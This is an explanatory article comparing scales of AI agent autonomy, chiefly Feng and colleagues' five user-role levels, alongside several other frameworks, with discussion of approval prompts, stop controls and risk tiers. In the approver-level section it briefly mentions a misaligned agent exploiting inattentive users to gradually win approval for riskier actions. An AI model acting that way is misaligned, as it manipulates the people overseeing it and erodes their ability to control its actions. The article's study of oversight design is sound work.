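# Levels of autonomy for AI agents defined by the user's role

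## What an AI agent does and what its user can control

An AI agent is software built on one or more AI models that takes actions in an environment, such as a computer or the web, to carry out a request. A plain chatbot returns text for a person to act on, while an agent running on the same model can open files, run programs, search the web and send messages, sometimes for hundreds of steps before anyone looks at the result. Developers make different choices about which steps require a person's input, and researchers have proposed several scales to describe these differences. The scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer.

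There is no settled definition of an agent. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 widely used products, noted that definitions differ from field to field, and declined to choose among them. The programmer Simon Willison defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", which is close to what engineers build.

### The loop

A language model on its own only produces text. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) explained how this works in Codex, the OpenAI coding agent he helps build.

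The harness first assembles a prompt containing general instructions, a list of the tools the model can call, a description of the computer the agent is running on, and finally the user's request. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a message for the user or a tool call, a structured instruction such as "run this command and report the output". If the model returns a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call, which ends the turn and returns control to the user. A single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls.

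The closing message can be a question instead of an answer, which means the agent has stopped partway to get something from the user. Some of the rules about when to stop are written in the prompt. Codex, for example, inserts a passage that lists the folders the agent may write to and explains when it should ask permission before running a command, so whether it stops to ask depends partly on the model following those instructions. Codex also has a sandbox that restricts file and network access, but it covers only the built-in tool for running commands. Tools that a user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

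### Six places to step in

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the guide to that company's coding agent, has a convenient example. A programmer asks the agent to fix the failing tests. (Tests are small programs that check whether a larger program behaves as it should.) The agent might run the tests, read the error output, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. The programmer could ignore all of it until the end, or could step in at any of these points:

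1. Writing the plan. The programmer works out which test to fix first and how, and gives the agent only small pieces of the job.
2. Editing the plan. Claude Code has a plan mode, in which the agent explores the code and proposes a plan without touching the source files. The programmer can strike out a step, for instance one that would rewrite code other teams rely on.
3. Answering a question. Perhaps the test fails because two files disagree about a date format, and only the programmer knows which is right.
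4. Approving an action. In manual mode the agent asks before each file edit and each command. A looser mode lets it edit files freely and still asks before most other commands.
5. Taking over. The programmer halts the agent, repairs the file by hand, and hands the work back or finishes it alone.
6. Stopping the run. Pressing Esc cancels whatever tool call is in progress.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives figures on how people and the agent use the third, fifth and sixth of these. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons behind 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions in Claude Code. When the agent stopped on its own, the most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). Missing passwords or access accounted for 12%, and requests for approval for 11%. When users interrupted, they were supplying missing context or a correction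 in 32% of cases, found the agent slow, stuck or excessive in 17%, and wanted to do the next step themselves in 7%. These numbers are best treated as rough, since a model did the sorting and Anthropic's privacy rules kept its researchers from reading the underlying sessions.

A user can also correct the agent without stopping it, by typing a message that the agent takes in once the current tool calls finish. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the user can undo the edit. But these copies can't reverse a change to a remote database or the deployment of new code to a live website, and neither can pressing Esc afterwards. For actions like these, requiring approval beforehand is much more useful than being able to stop the agent.

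Which of the six points a user meets in practice depends heavily on settings. When Anthropic published its study in February 2026, Claude Code's defaults made users approve each action by hand. According to the current guide, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor start in a different mode. In this mode, a classifier (a separate automated check) reviews most actions in the background and blocks the ones it rates as risky, without asking the user. Someone who installs a recent version and keeps the default settings therefore gives up most of the fourth control without choosing to.

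Other products differ even more. By the end of 2025, according to Staufer and colleagues, 20 of the 30 agents they surveyed documented a way to pause or stop a run, while four that ran on their own documented none. Command-line agents asked for confirmation before editing files or running commands. Browser agents, which click and type on web pages, mostly asked only at risky steps such as logging in or paying. Two of the five browser agents gave users no real way to intervene once a run had begun. The survey relied on public documentation and did not test the agents, so some may have stop controls that their documentation doesn't mention.

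### User, agency, autonomy, capability

People use these words loosely, which causes much of the disagreement over levels of autonomy. Feng and colleagues define each one narrowly.

The user is whoever makes the initial request to the agent, whether a person or another AI agent. If someone asks a general chatbot about a rash and the chatbot passes the question to a specialised medical agent, the person is the chatbot's user and the chatbot is the medical agent's user. The medical agent doesn't become a user by asking a question back, because it didn't start the exchange. An agent can therefore consult its user at every step without any human seeing the questions.

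Agency is the capacity to form an intention and act on it. Philosophers disagree about whether software can have intentions, and Feng and colleagues avoid the question by taking "intention" to mean any impetus for action. In practice, an agent's agency depends largely on its tools. An agent that can only call a calculator has very little. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a separate term, action space, for an agent's tools, its permissions and the systems it can communicate with.

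Autonomy is the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. An agent with only a calculator could be highly autonomous if it works through thousands of sums in the background. An agent with a browser, a code editor and access to someone's documents could be much less autonomous if its developer built it to check with the user at every step. Because autonomy is part of an agent's design, the developer sets it, and it doesn't automatically increase as models improve.

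Capability is how well an agent performs tasks, and researchers usually measure it by success on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems. If one coding agent repairs 80 bugs out of 100 and another repairs 40, the first is more capable, whether or not it asks before each edit. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic reported that the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was around 42 minutes. It warned that these times aren't directly comparable with METR's estimate, which measures how long a human would need rather than how long the model runs. Together, the figures support only the weaker claim that people were using the agent for much shorter stretches of independent work than its test results might suggest.

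### In, on and out of the loop

The older terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" partly overlap with levels defined by the user's role. As *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) defines them, a human in the loop approves every consequential action before it runs, while a human on the loop monitors through alerts or a dashboard and intervenes only in exceptional cases. When the human is out of the loop, the agent acts alone with occasional guidance. The programmer with the failing tests would approve each edit when in the loop, watch the log ready to press Esc when on the loop, and leave the agent to work and read the result afterwards when out of the loop.

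*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to three fields. In aviation, the person is there to prevent unintended harm. In the debate over autonomous weapons, the person authorises consequential actions. In machine learning, the person's corrections become training data. Someone approving a coding agent's edits may be doing all three while also trying to get their own work done.

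In 2012 Human Rights Watch described on-the-loop weapons as robots that select targets and use force under an operator who can override them. It still counted some of them as fully autonomous because their supervision was so limited that the human was effectively out of the loop. On that view, which also applies to AI agents, a person's place in the loop depends on how much they actually supervise, not only on whether they can override the system.

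Writers also disagree about what the phrases mean. The European Commission's expert group on AI defined human-in-the-loop as the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle, and conceded that in many cases this is neither possible nor desirable, according to the law firm Kramer Levin's summary, *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) uses the same phrase for systems where the AI drives the decisions and people step in selectively, which is roughly what others mean by on the loop. It calls systems where a person decides and the software assists "AI-in-the-loop". *Avatar Intelligence* (2026) adds a "human-for-the-loop" stage below the usual three and treats all four as levels in their own right. A vendor who promises a human in the loop could therefore mean that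 someone approves every command, or that someone is reachable when the software flags a problem.

### What should a level measure?

In the field of human factors, a level of automation is a point on a scale that describes how work is divided between a person and a machine. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the idea to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea equipment, and cites the SAE levels for self-driving cars as proof that such scales can serve as a basis for regulation.

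People disagree about whether levels of autonomy for AI agents should track what the agent can do, what it is allowed to do, or what is left to the person. When a user switches Claude Code from plan mode to auto mode, a grade based on capability stays the same because the model is the same, but a grade based on permissions goes up because plan mode forbids edits to the source files. Switching from manual mode to auto mode barely changes the agent's permissions, since it can reach the same files and much the same commands in both. However, the programmer approves each edit in manual mode, while a classifier does so in auto mode, so only a grade based on what is left to the person changes clearly.

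Each option has defenders. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, divides the main proposals as follows:

- Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade autonomy by the agent's task performance, so that an agent ranks higher the more of the work it can do without help.
- Morris and colleagues grade it by the role the AI plays towards the user, and suggest that higher levels become available as capability grows.
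- Feng and colleagues grade it by the role the user plays towards the agent, and hold that developers can set this separately from capability.

The case for grading by permission comes from related work. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) defines its levels by who has the authority to start a task, break it into parts, carry it out and change the working arrangement itself. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats permission and user role as two independent dimensions, with tools on one and the five user roles on the other. It also reports a rival argument that risks to people rise steadily with autonomy, and that semi-autonomous designs therefore strike a better balance. That argument raises the question of how much autonomy an agent should ever have, as well as how to label it.

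The options also suit different readers. Capability matters most to someone who worries that the controls will fail, because it limits the damage the agent could then do. An auditor can read many permissions off a settings file before the agent runs. A grade based on the user's role is useful to the user because it describes their job, but the job may be harder than the label suggests. Mitchell and colleagues complain that formal accounts of the user's changing role leave out the mental effort each role demands. An approver, for example, has to judge every decision as an expert in the task would, while keeping track of a plan the agent wrote.

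## Five levels named after the user's role

Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by the user's role when interacting with the agent. The user operates the agent at level 1 (L1), collaborates with it at L2, advises it at L3, approves what it does at L4, and can only watch it and shut it off at L5. The Knight First Amendment Institute published their essay as part of a project on AI and democratic freedoms. The essay is mainly for developers, who have to decide how much an agent does before it involves anyone.

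### Autonomy as a design decision

The scale depends on the claim that developers set an agent's autonomy. Feng and colleagues argue that even when the model, tools and environment are fixed, the developer still has to choose how often the agent turns to its user, and can let a fairly weak agent run alone if the task is simple and well defined. Developers set autonomy by constraining how the model behaves and by designing an interface that does or doesn't let the user intervene.

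The argument matters because when an agent acts alone, harms are harder to foresee and it is harder to work out who is accountable for them. Margaret Mitchell and three co-authors concluded in 2025 that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. If developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, they can heed that kind of warning and still make agents better, since a strong model can work at any of the five levels. Feng and colleagues also reject the idea that a more autonomous agent is a better one, because each step up involves trade-offs among usefulness, efficiency, accountability and cost.

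They accept that an agent's capability and environment influence its autonomy, but argue that neither determines it. So they propose measuring autonomy separately, using an "assisted evaluation" to find the least user involvement an agent needs to pass a success threshold.

### Why agency is a separate lever

Feng and colleagues treat agency and autonomy separately because they see them as two different ways to govern agents. There is no obvious way to rank their unsupervised calculator agent against one that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback, as a single score for both would require.

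The levers also suit different problems. If a company worries that its agent will delete customer records, it could take away the deletion tool, which lowers the agent's agency. If the agent needs that tool, the company could instead require a person's approval before each deletion, which lowers the agent's autonomy.

A drawback of this separation is that the level doesn't indicate how much damage an agent could do. An agent with a calculator and an agent with access to a company's bank account can both be L4.

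### The running example

Feng and colleagues imagine five versions of one agent that differ only in autonomy. All five have the same model, tools and environment, and each is asked for a research report on the economic impact of generative AI. The versions are sketches of what could happen at each level, and Feng and colleagues don't claim that any of them is the best design.

### User as operator (L1)

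With an L1 agent, the user breaks the request into smaller jobs. The user opens a search engine, and the agent suggests queries. While the user reads, the agent summarises a report at the click of a button or looks up further literature on a passage the user highlights. When the user downloads datasets and opens a code editor, the agent suggests code completions.

The agent may well be able to plan the whole report, but the user decides to read the literature first and look at the data afterwards. The agent can suggest ideas, but it acts on them only after the user approves. It also avoids judgement calls, such as which data sources are more reliable.

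Feng and colleagues think L1 fits high-stakes expert work, where mistakes have serious consequences or where leaving a person out would cause legal trouble. It also suits people trying to learn the skill themselves. The paper leaves open where long-term planning ends and short-term planning begins, and how an agent can tell that a choice depends on the user's preferences and it should pause. The second problem comes up even in the sketch, because an agent that summarises a report has already decided which parts matter.

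### User as collaborator (L2)

At this level, the agent drafts a plan and the user edits it directly, adding, changing or deleting steps. They then divide the work. In the sketch, the user hands over the reading and summarising of reports, and keeps the hypotheses and the data analysis. They work at the same time and put their findings into a shared document, where the user can change what the agent wrote. When the agent hits a paywall, it tells the user, who lets it skip the article.

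The user can also take over the agent's work at any moment. Feng and colleagues say this would help, for example, when the agent is stuck in an endless search for papers or has started inventing references.

L2 is the first level at which the agent works on its own tasks instead of following the user. It can therefore handle longer jobs, but it may be busy when the user wants it. The user and agent communicate more often at L2 than at any other level. Feng and colleagues recommend L2 when the agent is unreliable at some part of the task, or when the user gains something from doing part of it. A language learner, for instance, learns little from an agent that translates everything. The paper's open questions about L2 mostly concern how the user and agent hand work back and forth. Users don't know at first what the agent is good at, so they may delegate badly, and nobody has settled how an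 agent should respond when a user takes over halfway through.

### User as consultant (L3)

At L3 the agent leads. It writes a plan that starts with a broad literature review and ends with data analysis, and shows it to the user. The user says they would rather see the research questions before deciding on any data analysis, so the agent writes a new plan without the analysis. Later it asks the user which areas of the literature deserve a closer look and checks its references with them.

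The user can comment on the working document, pause the agent at a particular step, and ask it to revise finished work or rerun steps. But the user may have no way to take control and can't freely edit the agent's output, so they have to ask the agent to change even a paragraph.

For L3, Feng and colleagues focus on what consultation requires and name no particular type of task. The agent has to know what the user knows and ask while the answer is still useful. They expect that some agents will need a training period with each user, in which the agent has more to learn than the user does. They leave open when to consult, how to get good answers, and what to do when one requested change forces many others. In the running example, for instance, a change to the research questions could undo most of the reading that came after them.

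### User as approver (L4)

Before sending the request to an L4 agent, the user can list the actions that need approval, such as anything involving a login screen. The agent then shows the user its plan but doesn't ask for comments. As it gathers sources, it asks for passwords to articles that require a login and skips any others it can't open. It picks datasets by itself. When one analysis tool needs an API key (a password for software), the agent asks for it, and if the user has none, it changes the analysis to avoid the tool.

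At the end, the L4 agent asks the user to confirm that the report should be an informal document in bullet points, and offers other formats if the user refuses. Feng and colleagues use this request to distinguish L4 from L3. An L3 agent would have asked what the user wanted from the report, while the L4 agent has already chosen a format and asks only for approval. In this example, the user can approve the format but isn't told about the choice of dataset, which could affect the report's conclusions far more.

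Feng and colleagues think L4 is ideal for work with many small, low-stakes decisions, where constant questions would wear the user out and a wrong choice does little harm. They warn that the agent may store passwords, and that higher autonomy gives attackers more places to attack. They also raise three problems that they don't solve:

- Users who lose interest may approve everything without reading it.
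- A misaligned agent, meaning one whose objective conflicts with its user's, could take advantage of that and gradually get the user to approve riskier actions.
- An agent told to ask before consequential actions may not recognise which actions are consequential.

The first and last of these conflict. A developer can make the agent ask about more actions so that it misses fewer consequential ones, but each extra prompt makes the user more likely to stop reading them.

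### User as observer (L5)

The L5 agent takes the request and returns a finished report. It changes its plan as it reads, keeps notes, and writes and revises its research questions. It downloads data from government agencies and earlier economics papers, writes code to analyse the data, draws charts and rewrites the text several times. When something blocks it, it keeps trying or finds a way around the problem. The user can read the activity logs but can't give the agent any input. The only control is an emergency switch that shuts down everything the agent is doing.

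Feng and colleagues grant that the risks of building such an agent may outweigh the benefits in most cases, partly because small errors compound when nobody corrects them. They see two possible exceptions. One is a closed environment, such as a simulation, where the agent's actions can't affect the outside world. The other is a task where a developer can show that the user would make the result worse, perhaps because the material is too complex for the user to follow. The first exception is more convincing, because a user who can't follow the material will also struggle to tell from the logs when to shut the agent off. Feng and colleagues leave open what monitoring tools an observer needs and what should happen after a shutdown.

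### Where one level ends and the next begins

The differences are easiest to see side by side.

| Level | Who makes the plan | How the user can affect the work | When the agent contacts the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, operator | The user | Does the work and calls on the agent | To offer help or get approval to act |
| L2, collaborator | Both | Edits the agent's work or takes it over | Throughout, about progress and problems |
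| L3, consultant | The agent, with changes at the user's request | Answers questions, comments, pauses, asks for rework | For advice and preferences, and when blocked |
| L4, approver | The agent; the user can only read the plan | Approves, refuses, supplies passwords | Only when blocked or before consequential actions |
| L5, observer | The agent | Shuts the agent off | Never |

The user loses the ability to take over at L3 and any say in the plan at L4, and has only an off-switch at L5. The boundary between L2 and L3 is less clear than the others, because Feng and colleagues write only that an L3 agent "may" lack a takeover control.

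Approval prompts are a poor guide to an agent's level. An L1 agent asks for approval before acting on its own suggestions, and L2 and L3 agents also stop for missing passwords. L4 differs because the agent contacts the user only for these reasons. Classifying a product therefore requires knowing everything the agent asks about and every control it offers.

### Classifying real products

Feng and colleagues give example systems for every level, judged from public releases and demonstrations as of June 2025:

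- L1: Microsoft Copilot; ChatGPT Canvas, a shared editor for writing and code; and IdeaSynth, a research tool for developing ideas.
- L2: OpenAI's browser agent Operator, and two research projects on human-agent collaboration, Cocoa and Co-Gym.
- L3: Google's Gemini Deep Research, Replit Agent and GitHub's Copilot agent.
- L4: the coding agents SWE-agent and Devin, and Manus, a general-purpose agent.
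- L5: Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, and The AI Scientist, which its makers designed to automate scientific research from start to finish.

Both L5 examples are research systems, and Voyager acts only inside a game, which is consistent with the argument about closed environments. No commercial product on the list is above L4.

Operator has properties that point to more than one level. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), the user states a task and the agent "can handle the rest" in its own browser. It should ask for approval before significant actions, such as placing an order or sending an email, and it hands control back when it gets stuck. These properties match the approver's role at L4. But the user can also take over the browser at any point, and the agent asks the user to do so for logins and payment details. An L3 user may not be able to take over,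 so this ability places Operator at L2. On sensitive sites, such as email and financial services, Operator also required the user to supervise it closely, which is more than an approver has to do.

So users who see the L2 label would rightly expect to be able to step in, but they could also wrongly expect a partner that plans with them and divides up the work, as the L2 agent does in the running example. Each of the five roles covers both planning and controls, and a product can take its planning from one role and its controls from another.

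OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025, weeks after Feng and colleagues made their list. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, users could still interrupt the agent, take over its browser or stop a task, so the argument for L2 still applied. Other researchers have since used the same levels on newer products. For example, Staufer and colleagues included them in their index of 30 agents.

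### When the user is another AI

Earlier accounts of autonomy covered one person working with one AI. Feng and colleagues let the user be an AI agent as well, because in systems made of several agents the requests usually come from other agents. The same five roles describe how these agents interact. Feng and colleagues predict that if every agent is L1, each will wait for an operator to give it a task and nothing will happen. If every agent is L5, they may hardly communicate, which makes the system hard to steer, debug or audit. Feng and colleagues expect better results from a mixture of levels, or from many L2 agents working together. This is one reason they want third parties to issue autonomy certificates, so that developers can look up the level of an agent somebody else built.

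The drawback is that when an agent's user is another agent, its level doesn't show how much control the person who made the first request has. Suppose someone gives a task to a coordinating agent that runs at L5, and that agent passes the research to a second agent at L3. The research agent constantly consults its user, but its user is the coordinating agent. Its L3 label is accurate, yet the person can still only shut the system off.

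Several reasons for choosing a low level also assume that the user is human. Feng and colleagues recommend L1 and L2 partly so that users can learn a skill, and L1 partly to avoid disputes about accountability. An AI user doesn't need the practice, and it is unclear how it could be held accountable. To find out how much control people have over a system of agents, one would have to trace the requests back to the first person in the chain and see what that person can do.

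### A risk framework that uses the levels

Hannah Liu, Rhea Saxena and Shiv Asthana adopted the five levels in the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, which organisations can use to classify the agents they build as low, medium or high risk. An assessor first picks the agent's level. ARC treats L1 and L2 as low risk, L3 and L4 as medium and L5 as high. The assessor then scores the agent from 1 to 3 on up to twelve dimensions, including the sensitivity of its data, how many people a failure would affect, and whether its actions are reversible.

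An agent is high risk if it scores 3 on any dimension or operates at L5. Otherwise, a score of 2 on any dimension makes it medium risk. An agent is low risk only if it scores 1 on every dimension, and L3 or L4 can raise a borderline case from low to medium. Low-risk agents need audit logs and documentation, medium-risk agents need a kill switch and closer monitoring, and high-risk agents need outside validation and possibly the board's approval.

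In practice the level makes almost no difference to the risk tier. One of the twelve dimensions is autonomy, and an agent scores 1 on it only if a person is involved in every action. An L3 or L4 agent would normally score at least 2, which is enough to make it medium risk, and most L5 agents would score 3. In all seven of ARC's illustrative agent profiles, the tier would be the same if the assessor had left the level out.

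None of the seven is rated low risk, including the three that Liu and her co-authors place at L1 or between L1 and L2. An L1 autocomplete tool for programmers is in the medium tier because it retains information from the session and has access to internal code. A decision-support tool that only gives advice is in the high tier because such tools sometimes handle regulated data such as medical records.

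This is a reasonable result if the aim is to measure risk. A tool can leak medical records even when its user approves everything it does, and Feng and colleagues separated agency from autonomy because the two can differ in cases like this. But it means that the level is mainly descriptive in ARC, while the other scores decide the tier.

Assessors may also disagree about the level itself. ARC gives deep research agents as an example of "autonomous agents", a category it mostly puts at L5 in its profiles, but Feng and colleagues put Gemini Deep Research at L3. An assessor who followed ARC's category would automatically rate a deep research agent as high risk, while one who chose L3 would have to rely on the other scores. Liu and her co-authors acknowledge that scoring is subjective, and this shows in their own profiles. Their rubric reserves a 3 on "action authority" for agents with full power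 to execute transactions, yet they give a 1 to the agent whose job is purchasing and payments.

### Pairing autonomy with agency

Damir Safin and Dian Balta, in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, address the gap that the separation of agency from autonomy leaves. They keep the five user roles and add a matching scale for agency, aimed at public offices and other regulated settings:

1. The agent works only with the text it receives.
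2. It can use safe local tools, such as a program that checks a form for missing fields.
3. It can read outside sources, but can't change them.
4. It can make outside changes that are cheap to undo, such as drafts and pending records.
5. It can make changes that are costly to undo, such as payments and final submissions.

With separate scales for autonomy and agency, an agent that watches for new legislation and posts summaries on an internal dashboard can have high autonomy because it can only read. An agent that updates official records can have high agency because an official triggers each step. The main concern is an agent with high autonomy and high agency, such as one that files contracts from start to finish without sign-off. Safin and Balta think technical limits and legal requirements currently prevent most organisations from using such agents.

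Safin and Balta present this as a correction to Feng and colleagues, who treat the two properties as independent. They argue that the two are coupled because more autonomy leaves a person fewer chances to catch errors, so the agent has to be limited to actions it can get right by itself. Laws such as the EU AI Act reinforce the link by requiring human oversight of high-risk uses. Safin and Balta still agree with Feng and colleagues that a developer can set the two separately, since they draw them as separate axes, but they add that many of the possible settings are bad. They have no measurements to show where the bad settings begin, and they describe the curves in their diagram as qualitative.

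They lower autonomy by changing single steps in a workflow. A checkpoint always stops the agent at a fixed step so that a person can review its work. With escalation, the agent stops only when it judges that it can't safely continue. Their main example is a public-sector system that classifies incoming documents and emails each one to the right department. At first the designers considered having an expert confirm every email. As the classifier became more accurate, they dropped that checkpoint, and now the system sends only low-confidence items to an expert.

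Safin and Balta describe this system as L5 for the items it is confident about and L4 for the rest. Under Feng and colleagues' definitions, the whole system would be L4, because it works alone until it meets something it can't resolve and then turns to a person. Feng and colleagues grade the agent, while Safin and Balta grade each step or item. Grading by step shows more accurately which documents a person checks, but it also gives one system several levels at once, and the mix shifts whenever someone changes the confidence threshold.

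They also loosen the definition of L5. Their observer monitors the agent and "can intervene", and in one of their illustrations reviews the exceptions the agent flags. But Feng and colleagues' observer can only shut the agent off. An organisation that reports an L5 agent could therefore mean either that a supervisor handles the difficult cases or that nobody can influence the agent except by turning it off.

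## Other ways of grading agents proposed between 2023 and 2025

Comparing two scales is even riskier than comparing two readings of L5, because researchers have used the same words and numbers to mean different things. Four scales from 2023 to 2025 are the closest alternatives to grading by the user's role. They grade, respectively, the AI's role, the agent's independence (as one of several properties), the structure of the agent's program, and the task.

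### Naming the AI's role

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) proposed "Levels of AGI" so that people could compare models and assess risks on the way to AGI, instead of arguing about a single endpoint. The capability levels run from "emerging" (equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better) through "competent", "expert" and "exceptional" to "superhuman". A system can reach any of these in one narrow field or across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of September 2023 as emerging AGI.

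They gave autonomy its own scale, on which most of the names describe what the AI does for a person:

- Level 0, no AI. The person does everything.
- Level 1, tool. The person controls the task and automates routine parts of it, for example with a grammar checker.
- Level 2, consultant. The AI does substantial work, such as summarising documents, but only when a person calls on it.
- Level 3, collaborator. The person and the AI work as equals and coordinate their goals and tasks.
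- Level 4, expert. The AI drives the work, and the person gives guidance and feedback or does some of the parts.
- Level 5, agent. The AI is fully autonomous.

Morris and colleagues paired each level with the capability at which people could successfully deploy and adopt an AI in that role. They thought an AI consultant, for example, would likely become workable with expert-level narrow AI or emerging AGI, and would bring risks of over-trust and targeted manipulation. A fully autonomous agent would likely require exceptional AGI or superintelligence, and would bring risks of misalignment and concentrated power. The best reason to prefer their scale is that a regulator who sees capability rising can use it to anticipate which working arrangements will become practical and what could go wrong with them. The five user roles describe how much control a person has, but not whether the model is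 good enough for the arrangement to work.

Morris and colleagues' scale also has a level for not using AI, which the user roles lack. They argue that more capable AI makes higher levels possible but doesn't require anyone to use them. Even if fully self-driving cars were widely available, people might still drive themselves to learn how, to pass a licence exam, for fun, or because extreme weather had stopped the sensors from working.

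The forecasts are hard to check because Morris and colleagues didn't propose a benchmark for their capability levels. People can therefore disagree about whether a model is "exceptional", and so about whether full autonomy is premature. The Google-led follow-up *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) still described a lack of empirical grounding, and proposed a taxonomy of human cognitive abilities for measuring progress. The original forecasts are also inconsistent, because Morris and colleagues expect a fully self-driving car to be a narrow system but list only general systems as likely to unlock full autonomy.

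### Where the two ladders meet

Feng and colleagues also use the words "consultant" and "collaborator", but for the person. The two scales line up roughly as follows:

| AI's role in Morris and colleagues | Closest user role in Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|
| 0, no AI | None |
| 1, tool | L1, operator |
| 2, consultant | L1, operator |
| 3, collaborator | L2, collaborator |
| 4, expert | L3, consultant |
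| 5, agent | L4, approver, and L5, observer |

"Consultant" is the word most likely to mislead, because it can describe either the AI or the user. If a vendor advertises a "consultant-level" agent, the buyer could be doing the work and asking the AI for help, or the agent could be doing the work and asking the buyer. "Collaborator" is less confusing because it fits both sides, but it is level 3 when it describes the AI and level 2 when it describes the user.

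Morris and colleagues have two levels at which the person is in charge and calls on the AI, but only one for full autonomy. Feng and colleagues have one such person-led level, and they separate approvers (L4) from observers (L5). Morris and colleagues assume that a fully autonomous AI "knows when to consult humans", which an L5 agent never does, so much of their top level belongs at L4. The difference between approvers and observers mattered less in 2023, since Morris and colleagues considered autonomous personal assistants still out of reach.

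### Autonomy as one of four properties

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade autonomy on a six-level scale inspired by the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) levels of driving automation. They define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control, and call whoever directs the agent, usually a person or group, the principal.

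- A.0, no autonomy. The system acts only as the principal dictates.
- A.1, restricted. It automates a single task, and the principal directly oversees everything else.
- A.2, partial. It automates a range of tasks, but the principal must stay engaged and ready to take control.
- A.3, intermediate. It does most tasks independently and relies on the principal for critical decisions.
- A.4, high. It does every task in certain circumstances, and the principal keeps oversight for when those circumstances don't hold.
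- A.5, full. It does every task without oversight or control.

Taken literally, A.5 goes further than L5, because an observer still has an off-switch.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that an agent's autonomy helps determine what oversight it needs, but that regulators need to know more than its autonomy. An agent at autonomy level A.1 might need only periodic review, while one at A.4 might need continuous monitoring and a way to override it. But an agent that recommends trades also differs greatly from one that executes trades worth millions of dollars, however independently each works. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore grade three other properties, each from 0 to 5.

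Efficacy is an agent's power to affect its environment. Its grade depends on how much the agent can change (nothing, a little, a substantial amount, or nearly everything) and where it acts (in a simulation, in the outside world through people, or directly in the physical world). An agent that can only observe scores E.0 in any environment. An agent with a little effect on a simulation scores E.1, and each step up in impact or environment adds a point, so comprehensive control of a physical environment scores E.5. Goal complexity ranges from having no goal, to breaking a complex goal into subgoals, to generating new goals without limit. Generality ranges from having no use in any domain, to mastering a single game, to handling the full range of human cognitive tasks.

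Together the four grades make a profile. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, a model from Anthropic, it looks like this:

- Autonomy is A.3, because the model can carry out long sequences of actions without direct supervision.
- Efficacy is E.3, because it acts mostly through people but can also change things directly by calling other software.
- Goal complexity is GC.4, because it can coordinate several objectives.
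- Generality is G.3, because it can work with language, computers and analytical problems.

AlphaGo also gets A.3, but it scores only E.1, GC.2 and G.1 because it can only play Go. The autonomy grades alone give no reason to supervise the two differently. The profile also shows how an agent changes when a developer gives the same model new tools or memory, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest reassessing agents regularly for each deployment.

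The efficacy grade partly fills the same gap as Safin and Balta's agency scale. One difference is that a read-only agent scores zero for efficacy, even if it reads confidential files. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the grid as initial guidance and suggest it may need further dimensions, such as speed, scale and reversibility.

The autonomy grades have a different problem, inherited from the driving levels. Driving is one well-understood job, so it makes sense to ask whether a system can do all of it. For a general agent, the assessor first has to decide which tasks count. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give AlphaGo A.3, for example, because people start and end its games, fix technical problems and make sure it follows tournament rules. But AlphaGo chooses every move itself, so an assessor who counted only the playing would probably have given it A.4.

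They consider A.5 undesirable unless the system's effects are fully contained and its capabilities are well aligned and significantly limited. This could allow an agent confined to a simulation, much like the exception Feng and colleagues make for closed environments.

### Grading by who controls the program

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, allow no such exception. They wrote at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and adapted their scale from earlier work by Roucher and co-authors. It measures how much the model controls a program's flow, meaning which steps the program runs and in what order. Suppose a company writes a program to deal with customers' emails:

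1. Simple processor. The model summarises an email and the program prints the summary. Nothing the model writes affects what the program does next.
2. Router. The model decides whether the email is a complaint or an order, and the program follows whichever path the developer wrote for it.
3. Tool call. The model chooses a function, such as one that issues refunds, and fills in the amount.
4. Multi-step agent. The model keeps choosing functions until it decides that the job is finished.
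5. Fully autonomous agent. The model writes new code and runs it.

On the scale proposed by Mitchell and colleagues, a person decides which functions exist at the first four levels, and the system decides at the fifth. The scale is attractive because it describes a definite property of the software that an assessor could find by inspecting the code.

To support their position, they collected statements about agents from product marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news articles. They drew 14 values from these statements, including accuracy, privacy, safety and efficiency, and considered how higher levels of autonomy affect each one. The results were mixed for some values. For instance, agents become more assistive at each level, and accurate ones can save people more time. They concluded that the risks to privacy, safety and security grow with the level.

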